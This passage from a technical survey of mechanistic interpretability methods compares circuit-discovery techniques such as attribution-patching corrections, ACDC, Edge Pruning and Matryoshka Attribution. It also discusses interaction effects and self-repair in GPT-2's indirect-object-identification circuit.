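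The calculation assumes that the subset estimates are approximately unbiased and normally distributed, so strong interactions can make the bound wrong. Even a correct bound covers only the effect of intervening on one component alone, averaged over prompts. It cannot rule out a backup head that matters only when another head is missing, or a component with a large effect on one prompt and none on the rest. Kramár and colleagues did find a few components that responded only to a particular name.

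### Learning from the errors of the estimate

An exact patch also shows how wrong the estimate for that component was. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use these errors to correct the estimates for components they have not patched. Their method, Guided-AP, dates from October 2026. If $g_i$ is the attribution-patching estimate for component $i$ and $I_i$ is the exact effect, the final estimate is

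$$\hat{I}_i = \begin{cases} I_i & \text{for patched components} \\ g_i + c_i & \text{for all others} \end{cases}$$

On a single prompt, the correction $c_i$ is the same for every component. With a budget of 256 exact patches for the neurons in one layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight random neurons from each group. These 64 neurons are the pilot sample.
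3. Calculate the error $I_i - g_i$ for each neuron in the sample, and take the median as the correction.
4. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the sample.
5. Add the correction to the estimates of all unpatched neurons.

The median matters because a few errors are very large. If five pilot errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, the median of 0.02 is close to the error for most neurons. Correcting by the mean of 0.196 would make most estimates worse. The sample must also represent the whole layer. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the result was worse than no correction in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

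Guided-AP had a lower average error than a version of verification that had the same running time and used all of it on the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17% lower on IOI, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, it was 14% to 18% lower with exact patches for only 1% of each layer's neurons. The IOI result for that model comes from just ten prompts.

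These gains apply to estimates that were already accurate. In a comparison on 30 Gemma prompts per task, the total error of uncorrected attribution patching was only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total size of the effects. Guided-AP reduced this to 0.7% to 1.2%. Both Guided-AP and ordinary verification found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The correction is therefore more useful for measuring a whole layer than for finding its most important neurons. Some of the shared error may be rounding error, because the gains on Gemma fell to between 10% and 23% when Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference outputs with higher numerical precision.

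The time saved depends on the accuracy a researcher wants. Verification alone needed 2,416 patches per layer to bring the error on IOI below 1%, and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, 32 patches were enough and verification was faster. Derivative-based corrections did badly in this comparison. On IOI, a five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds.

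A second version of Guided-AP corrects its estimates using errors measured on earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches on attention heads across 50 prompts and calculated each head's average error. They then added this error to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, without patching anything on those prompts. For factual completion, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. That is an easier comparison than the one for single prompts. Only 13% to 18% of the heads were corrected, so this small share must have caused most of the error.

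Such a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because Zhang and colleagues patched heads on the prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts were not typical. In the cases where the correction helped, it would have to be used on about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as the initial patches required.

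Past errors can also guide the choice of which heads to patch, but this requires estimating the size of each head's error regardless of sign, not just its average error. A head whose error is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half needs no correction to its average, but it is one of the most useful heads to patch on each prompt. Choosing heads by the expected size of their errors was less reliable than correcting their averages. With 16 patches per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, choosing heads this way reduced the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with verification using the same total compute.

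### ACDC

All these methods estimate the effects of separate components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead search directly for a circuit. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the kind of backward search that Wang and colleagues carried out by hand for IOI:

1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$, and order the components from the output back to the input.
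2. Take the first component and one of the edges into it. Replace the signal on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and keep all previously removed edges replaced as well.
3. Run the model and measure the KL divergence between its output and the full model's output.
4. Remove the edge permanently if the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat this for the other edges into the component, then move on to the next component.

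For an edge $e$, the condition for removal is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

When ACDC has removed every edge out of a component, the edges into it can no longer affect the output, so ACDC removes those too. In effect, the search continues upstream only from the edges it has kept, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it.

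ACDC tests each edge with all the earlier removals in place. If two heads can replace each other, ACDC removes the edge from the first one it tests, because the second still works, and then keeps the edge from the second, because the answer now depends on it. The resulting circuit gives the right answer but includes only one of the two heads, and the order of the tests determines which one. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer that they built with two interchangeable heads.

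The order of testing also affected their results on a trained model. They normally tested edges from later layers first and, within a layer, heads with higher numbers first. On a task in which a two-layer model continues repeated sequences, testing the heads within each layer in the opposite order gave better circuits. Head numbers are arbitrary, so this difference comes from the search, not the model's mechanism.

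The threshold limits how much each removal can add to the divergence, but not how much all the removals add together. With $\tau = 0.01$, a thousand removals that each add 0.005 all pass the test, and together they add 5. A researcher therefore has to try several thresholds and measure the faithfulness of each resulting circuit.

On Greater-Than, one run of ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. On IOI, with a threshold of 0.0575, it found nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed the Negative Name Movers. Lowering the threshold to 0.004 recovered them, but the resulting circuit had 443 edges and included several heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC did not find the Negative Name Movers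 at any threshold, because removing them improves the score.

They also tried to make ACDC match the full model's logit difference instead of maximizing it, but this was unstable. During one run of an early version on IOI, the circuit's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0. The same removal could bring the circuit closer to the model or move it further away, depending on whether the current logit difference was too high or too low, so the result depended even more on the order of the tests.

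ACDC runs the model about once on the whole set of prompts for each edge it tests, and it cannot test all edges in parallel because each decision changes the circuit used in the next test. The IOI search took eight minutes on one A100 GPU, with 50 prompts and without separating the heads' queries, keys and values. Some searches that did separate them and kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours.

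### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also search backwards from the output, but they use stored activations from a single run of the model instead of patching. They start with the residual stream at the last layer, keep the vectors in its sum whose importance is above a threshold, and repeat this for the places those vectors came from.

If a state $y$ is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ depends on how close it is to the total:

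$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, the vectors (4, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) sum to (3, 1). Their proximities are 2, 1 and 0, so their importances are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

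The method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 IOI prompts, compared with eight minutes for ACDC. Researchers can apply it to any text because it needs no corrupted prompts. Ferrando and Voita used it on 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2-7B and found that heads that attend to the previous token are important in general, not just for particular tasks.

However, a component's share of a sum can differ from its causal effect. In the example, the method gives the vector (−1, 0) no importance, even though removing it would change the total. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it does not measure how a component changes where later heads attend. A large vector may also carry information unrelated to the answer.

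On IOI, the routes contained most of the heads in the handmade circuit, along with others that were active on almost every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed these general-purpose heads by subtracting the results for prompts with three different names, but this brings back the need for a matched prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how language models handle different languages, used both the routes method and path patching. It reports the same trade-off, in that the routes method needs no matched prompts but finds larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does.

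The choice of matched prompt can greatly affect what a search finds. On Greater-Than, the usual corrupted prompt changes the starting year to one that ends in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads remained important on these prompts, since the model still has to avoid "00". When the year ended in "00", the heads specific to the task became less important. A search that compares the original prompts only with the "01" prompts could therefore miss part of the mechanism.

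Later work has continued to look for circuits without patching. Makou and colleagues describe ACC++, which traces a circuit from one forward pass by breaking down the matrices that determine how queries match keys.

### A trained search policy

ACDC starts its search from scratch for every new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a neural network, called a policy, to do the search, so that experience with some behaviours could help with others. The policy starts with 3,000 of GPT-2 small's edges, chosen by their EAP-IG scores. At each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all remaining edges that lead out of one component, or stops. One forward pass then measures the faithfulness of the remaining edges.

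Khadka trained the policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to a better result. The reward for each step is the change in

$$\Phi(f, k) = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\ f^* - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left out of $K = 3{,}000$, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness and $f^*$ is a target. The first term rewards small circuits, and the second penalizes circuits below the target. The weight $\lambda$ is much larger than $w$, so the policy gains little by sacrificing faithfulness to save edges.

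The training set had four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. Khadka then tested the policy on seven other behaviours, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name. Without further training, it found circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.83 on all seven, based on KL divergence instead of logit difference. Brief extra training on each behaviour usually made the circuits smaller and more faithful.

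The table compares some of these circuits with the smallest ones that ACDC and EAP-IG found at a target faithfulness of 0.9. Each entry gives the number of edges, followed by the faithfulness. The MechRL results for the last three behaviours include the extra training.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
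| Gendered pronouns | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Opposite statements | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |
| Capitals of countries | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found smaller circuits than MechRL on nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. On the tenth, naming capitals, ACDC never reached the target faithfulness, and MechRL fell just short of it. The sizes are not perfectly comparable because many of MechRL's circuits exceeded the target. EAP-IG used by far the least compute and did well when a few edges accounted for most of the behaviour, but it often needed thousands of edges when the behaviour was more spread out.

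MechRL used about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 19,900 for ACDC. But its initial training took about 600,000 passes, and the extra training took another 40,000 per behaviour, more than a complete ACDC search. Without the extra training, MechRL would use about 5,700 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC on average, so it would need roughly a hundred behaviours to make up for the initial training.

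The policy improved on the ranking it started from. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as the same number of edges from the top of the EAP-IG ranking, and between 30% and 50% of its edges came from further down the ranking. But it searches only the first 3,000 edges, so it cannot recover any that EAP-IG ranked lower. Khadka left out induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit required a starting set of about 16,000 edges, which is half the graph and too many for the policy to search.

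## Learning which components to keep

ACDC and MechRL remove edges one at a time or in small batches, and run the model after each decision. Mask learning adjusts the whole circuit at once. Every component or edge gets a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps its own output and 0 replaces that output. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, then searches for good mask values while the model's weights stay fixed. (Researchers also use masks to look for a hypothesised variable inside activations, which is a different problem.)

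### From subsets to gradients

A component $i$ with mask value $z_i$ passes on a blend of the activation it computes and its activation on the corrupted prompt:

$$\tilde{a}_i = z_i\, a_i + (1 - z_i)\, a_i(x_{\text{corr}})$$

In its simplest form, training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{M} \,\|\, \mathcal{M}_z) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term measures how far the output of the masked model $\mathcal{M}_z$ is from the full model's output. The second is a penalty that pushes every mask value towards 0. A component keeps a high mask value only if lowering that value would increase the first term by more than it would reduce the penalty.

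One backward pass gives the slope of the first term for all mask values:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z_i} = \big(a_i - a_i(x_{\text{corr}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}}{\partial \tilde{a}_i}$$

This slope is the attribution-patching estimate with its sign reversed, but measured in a model where other components are already partly replaced. Training recomputes the slopes after every update. If two heads can substitute for each other and the mask value of one falls, the slope for the other grows and keeps that head in the circuit. The KL divergence also becomes usable, because the penalty moves the masks away from the point where the KL divergence's gradient is zero.

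The final circuit must keep or replace each component completely, so fractional mask values must be rounded. A value of 0.3 may preserve the behaviour because later layers need only a weak signal, but rounding it to 0 may destroy the behaviour. Penalising the number of nonzero values would match the goal better, but that number changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used a solution from earlier work on pruning, the hard-concrete distribution, which makes each mask value random during training. For a random number $u$ between 0 and 1,

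$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \theta\Big)\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

The second formula stretches $s$ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so that many draws are exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts $\theta$, and the penalty is the probability that the mask is not zero, which changes smoothly:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma(\theta + \beta \log 11)$$

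With $\beta = 2/3$ and $\theta = 0$, about 17% of draws remove the component, 17% keep it fully, and the rest keep it partially. At $\theta = 3$, 80% keep it fully and 1% remove it.

Cao and colleagues used a method they called subnetwork probing to look for parts of BERT, an older language model, that could perform linguistic tasks such as labelling each word's part of speech. Their masks set weights to zero instead of substituting corrupted activations, and could cover single weights, neurons or whole weight matrices. The subnetworks for part-of-speech labelling were in earlier layers than those for recognising names of people and places.

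### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on edges. Component $v$ then receives

$$r_v = \sum_{u} \Big( z_{uv}\, o_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, o_u(x_{\text{corr}}) \Big)$$

where $o_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$. Each component now has its own version of the residual stream, so the program must store all earlier outputs separately, which takes much more memory than the usual running total.

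The researcher chooses a target $t$ for the proportion of edges to remove. If $s$ is the current proportion, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

Training also raises $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ while the circuit misses the target. In GPT-2 small, the target rose gradually over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Edge masks alone left too many edges, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each component that can remove all its outgoing edges together. After training, they rounded every mask to 0 or 1.

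"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence patterns, using circuits that keep about 3.4% of the edges. With 200 prompts, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for edge attribution patching. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC more than five hours, and attribution patching 21 seconds. With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning took 51 minutes and attribution patching 3.4 hours. Edge Pruning's time hardly changed because it runs 3,000 steps of 32 prompts regardless of the dataset's size.

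Bhaskar and colleagues ran their largest experiment on CodeLlama-13B, a model for programming with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one mask for prompts that gave an instruction and another for prompts that gave three solved examples. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 1,120 GPU-hours.

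| Prompt | Edges in circuit | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 82.0% | 79.3% | 90.0% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 89.3% | 87.3% | 91.3% |

Both circuits contain less than 0.04% of the edges and come within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy, but they give a different answer from the model on about one prompt in ten. The circuits share 653 edges, which on their own reach 72.5% accuracy with the instruction and 68.3% with the examples. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region, in which two heads seem to jointly compute the value of a subexpression.

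A run with one target produces one circuit, so a researcher who wants to see how faithfulness changes with circuit size has to train a new mask for each size. Training masks for ten sizes in CodeLlama-13B would take about 11,000 GPU-hours. An attribution method avoids this because its scores rank all the edges, and the researcher can cut the ranking at any point to get a circuit of the corresponding size.

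### Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a mask that also gives a ranking. It has no sparsity penalty. A randomly chosen budget decides how much of the model each training step may keep:

1. Give each of the $n$ components a score $s_i$ of 0.
2. Draw a prompt pair and a budget $k$ between 1 and $n - 1$.
3. Find the constant $c_k$ for which the mask values $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ add up to $k$.
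4. Run the model on the clean prompt, and blend each component's output with its corrupted value according to $\alpha_i$.
5. Calculate the loss and its gradient with respect to the scores. On MIB, the loss is lower when the logit difference is higher.
6. Update the scores and return to step 2.

Suppose four components have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. For a budget of 2, the constant is −0.5 and the mask values are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. For a budget of 1, the constant is about −1.9 and the values are 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05. If the scores were ten times as large, a budget of 2 would keep the first two components almost completely and replace the other two.

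Changing the budget adds the same constant to every score, so it never changes their order. The ten highest-scoring components are therefore always among the twenty highest. Because every training step uses the same scores with a different budget, training has to produce an order that works across all sizes.

The best circuit of ten components may not be part of the best circuit of twenty, so requiring circuits to be nested could make some of them worse. On MIB, the loss seems small. Arora and colleagues trained two older kinds of mask separately at several sizes. On average, the larger circuit contained 97% of the smaller circuit's components with the first kind of mask and 90% with the second, a version of Edge Pruning for whole components. Combining the separate runs took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka Attribution and gave a lower average score.

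The gradient in step 5 explains the connection to earlier methods. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss as $\alpha_i$ changes, which is again a difference in activation multiplied by a gradient. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i (1 - \alpha_i)\,(g_i - \bar{g})$$

where $\bar{g}$ is an average of all the slopes, weighted by $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$. The average appears because the budget is fixed, so keeping more of one component means keeping less of the others. The factor $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ is largest for components near the cutoff. It is 0.25 at a mask value of 0.5 and only 0.01 at 0.99.

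On the first step, all scores are equal, so every mask value is $t = k/n$. The update is then an attribution-patching score from a uniformly blended model, minus the average score. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate $\eta$, the expected first update over all budgets is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta s_i] \approx -\eta \int_0^1 t(1-t)\,\big(g_i(t) - \bar{g}(t)\big)\, dt$$

This is a form of integrated gradients that gives the most weight to the middle of the path. After the first step, the scores differ, and each slope comes from a model that keeps some components more than others. A component's score then depends on which other components the circuit is likely to contain.

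The choice of optimiser can weaken this connection. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each score's update by the recent size of its gradient. With Adam's usual settings, the first update keeps only the gradient's sign, so the score of a neuron with a negligible effect moves as far as the score of an important one. For neurons and sparse features, Arora and colleagues changed a constant in Adam so that larger gradients again produced larger updates.

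The soft masks are also important. Arora and colleagues tested a variant that used all-or-nothing masks when running the model and passed the gradients directly to the scores. On IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, this variant scored 0.25, no better than a random ranking.

### Benchmark results and overshoot

Matryoshka Attribution's edge rankings achieved the highest CPR on MIB, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their lead over the next-best method ranged from 46% to 343% across the twelve combinations of model and task. For whole components, Matryoshka Attribution beat exact patching with 500 training steps per task, while exact patching needed between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes. The rankings from weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka Attribution's mainly on MLP blocks and much less on attention heads.

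The average is fairly stable across three random seeds, but some individual results vary more. For Llama-3.1-8B on the harder ARC questions, the main run scored 2.99, but the average over the three seeds was 2.50.

Training here maximises the logit difference, so it tends to leave out components that lower the correct answer's logit. This leads to overshoot, where faithfulness rises above 1, which raises the CPR score. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues measured the area above a faithfulness of 1 separately from the area below it, and found that overshoot accounted for most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR over their own method, JuntaLearner.

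Compactness, which counts right answers and favours small circuits, does not reward overshoot. The next table compares integrated gradients in Llama-3.1-8B with two versions of Matryoshka Attribution, one that samples all budgets equally often and one that mostly samples small budgets. Each entry lists CPR and then compactness, averaged over eight tasks on subject-verb agreement and arithmetic.

| Components | Integrated gradients | Matryoshka, all budgets | Matryoshka, mostly small budgets |
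|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1.14 / 0.50 | 1.45 / 0.51 | 1.38 / 0.51 |
| MLP neurons | 1.47 / 0.60 | 6.22 / 0.56 | 3.90 / 0.62 |
| MLP neurons and attention heads | 1.30 / 0.60 | 6.25 / 0.55 | 4.41 / 0.62 |

For neurons, the standard version has more than four times the CPR of integrated gradients but lower compactness. Drawing mostly small budgets raises compactness slightly above that of integrated gradients but loses much of the gain in CPR. For sparse features of MLP outputs, the standard version has a CPR of 5.83, compared with 1.20 for integrated gradients.

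The same contrast appears for edges, the components in the leaderboard entry. On MIB's validation set, the standard version had a CPR of 6.59 and a compactness of 0.83, while EAP-IG had 1.56 and 0.93. Using mostly small budgets raised the standard version's compactness from 0.83 to 0.92 and lowered its CPR only to 6.29. For whole components, turning off learning lowered CPR from 2.06 to 1.33 but compactness only from 0.48 to 0.47. Most of the gain in CPR therefore does not reflect small circuits giving the right answer more often.

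The rankings from one task can be useful for others. For example, scores from subtraction work well for addition, and the same two attention heads rank highly for both tasks.

### Subsets that the intact model does not use

Training a mask tests whether a subset of components can produce a behaviour when the rest are replaced, but the intact model may produce it in another way. Suppose head A normally supplies the answer and head B does so only when A is disabled. A circuit with B alone can reproduce the full model's output and is the same size as a circuit with A alone. The loss therefore does not favour A, even though B contributes nothing in a normal run.

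Optimisation can also find useful subsets in an untrained network. Cao and colleagues gave BERT's layers random weights, kept its trained word embeddings, and trained new masks. Accuracy on part-of-speech labelling was 87.5%, compared with 93.4% in the trained model. With random embeddings as well, it was still 71.5%. Part of this accuracy comes from a small classifier trained along with the masks, and many words can be labelled without context. On a task that depends more on context, identifying the grammatical relations between words, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 54.3% with random layers and 39.8% with everything random. A high score after mask training should therefore be compared with the score the same procedure achieves on a random network.

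Different runs can also select different subsets. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks for GPT-2 small from 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits had almost the same size and faithfulness, but for most pairs, only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in both. Makou and colleagues found that repeated runs of ACDC, which doesn't train masks, also produced circuits with different edges that did the same job.

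A more flexible mask can recover a behaviour more easily, which makes its success harder to interpret. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) carries a circuit from one model to another by multiplying the first model's component scores by a learned matrix and turning the result into a soft mask over the second model's components. Training adjusts the matrix until the masked second model recovers the clean behaviour. The matrix has an entry for every pair of components, one from each model, so it could turn a single set of scores into any mask. Recovering one behaviour in training would therefore not show that the models share a mechanism. Recovering behaviours outside the training set would be better evidence.

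Researchers can check a learned circuit by comparing each edge's effect in the circuit with its effect in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues removed each edge of four circuits, first from the circuit and then from the full model, and measured the change in output each time. Every tested edge that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. But some edges had an effect only in the circuit, perhaps because the full model has backup components that the circuit lacks. The check covers only edges that the mask kept, so it cannot reveal important ones that the mask left out. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend verifying any conclusion from a circuit on the full model.

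Another check, kill, measures the effect of replacing only the circuit. In Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues' comparison on 15 model-task combinations, Matryoshka Attribution and a ranking by exact single-head effects had about the same average CRS for faithfulness (0.58 and 0.59). For kill, Matryoshka Attribution scored 0.55 and the exact ranking scored 0.64. The heads that Matryoshka Attribution ranked highest could support the behaviour, but the intact model depended on them less than on the heads that the exact ranking put first.

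## Effects that depend on other components

An activation patch measures what a component does while all the other components are in one particular state. A head that seems unimportant in the intact model may become essential once another head is removed. The separate effects of components can therefore be misleading about their joint effect, even if each is measured exactly. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called an interaction.

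### Two switches

Two switches, $a$ and $b$, are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run. The table shows how much noising (turning switches off) lowers the output and how much denoising (turning them on) raises it.

| Output | Noising one | Noising both | Denoising one | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max($a$, $b$) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a \times b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
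| $a + b$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the output depends on two switches, each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the output is their maximum, noising either switch alone changes nothing, so a ranking by single effects would discard both, but denoising either one alone restores the full output. If the output is their product, noising either switch alone lowers it by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2 while the joint effect is 1, and denoising either one alone changes nothing. If the output is their sum, the single effects add up to the joint effect in both directions, which is not true of the maximum or the product.

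*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. It proves that noising cannot recover complete OR gates and denoising cannot recover complete AND gates, while either one recovers ADDER gates. It also shows that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains only one edge from each OR gate. A search that rewards small, faithful circuits will therefore tend to leave out backups.

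### Self-repair and backup heads

Language models often behave like the maximum. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to produce such compensation. Researchers now call this self-repair.

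Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. They studied individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data, comparing each head's direct effect on the logits with the total change in the logits after they replaced its output. If a head directly adds 1.0 to a logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.3, later components have made up the other 0.7. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete. They traced part of it to layer normalization, which rescales whatever remains in the residual stream, and part to MLP neurons that erase less of the answer after the ablation than they normally do.

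Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this kind of redundancy is a problem for any method that intervenes on one component at a time. Such redundancy is also common, since engineers can often delete much of a trained network without significantly reducing its performance.

The IOI circuit shows how large the compensation can be. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) zeroed the outputs of GPT-2 small's three Name Mover heads, then measured each head group's direct contribution to the logit difference.

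| Group | Intact model | Name Movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Full logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The model lost a direct contribution of 2.52, but its logit difference fell by only 0.28. The Backup Name Movers made up 1.11 of the loss, and the other heads made up 1.16. The heads' contributions do not add up to the full logit difference because MLPs also contribute.

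*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes apparent self-repair to a coupling that already exists in the intact model, rather than to dormant parts that start working when the main ones fail, which is the usual account. Suppose a head always subtracts a third of what the Name Movers add. If they add 3, the head subtracts 1, so removing them lowers the total by only 2, although nothing has taken over their job. On IOI, the seven heads that follow the paper's rule all offset the Name Movers in this way. The paper's account fits the change among the other 133 heads, which include the Negative Name Movers, better than the change among the Backup Name Movers, whose combined contribution was already positive before the removal and then tripled.

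### The interaction inside a single patch

Patching one component already involves an interaction, because the rest of the model is still running on one prompt or the other. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, published in June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues separate this interaction from the component's own effect with four runs. Let $Y_{11}$ be the logit difference on the clean prompt and $Y_{00}$ the logit difference on the corrupted one. In $Y_{10}$, only the component has its clean value, and in $Y_{01}$, only the component has its corrupted value. Then

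$$\underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{01}}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y_{10} - Y_{00}}_{\text{pure indirect effect}} + \underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}}_{\text{interaction}}$$

With this sign convention, a positive effect means the component favours the right answer. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, which is "pure" because the component is the only source of information from the clean prompt. If the output is the maximum of the two switches, the pure effect of either switch is 1 and the interaction is −1, so the noising effect is 0. If the output is their product, the pure effect is 0 and the interaction is +1.

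Every component of a transformer can have such an interaction because information can always bypass it through the residual stream and, if the component is a head, through the other heads in its layer. Later layers process the sum of the component's output and this other information nonlinearly, so the effect of changing one term in the sum can depend on the others.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues also prove that the interaction depends on curvature. If $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the corresponding difference in everything that bypasses it, then

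$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian of the logit difference, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear in that region, and small if the two prompts produce similar activations. In attribution patching's error, the component's own change appears on both sides of the Hessian, so correcting that error does not remove the interaction. A perfect correction gives the exact noising effect, with the interaction included.

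The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects how well noising and denoising agree. The next table gives the rank correlation between their orderings of GPT-2 small's heads, where 1 means the orderings are identical.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
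| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, year changed to "01" | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The agreement was lower in some larger models. It fell to 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

On IOI with unrelated names, the two directions give conflicting results for some of the circuit's most important heads. The values are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, and the ranks order all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

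| Head | Class | Pure effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

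Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but the interaction cancels nearly all of it. Noising makes head 9.6 look harmful, since corrupting its output raises the logit difference. Each head can produce "Mary" on its own, but in the intact model other heads compensate when either one is corrupted.

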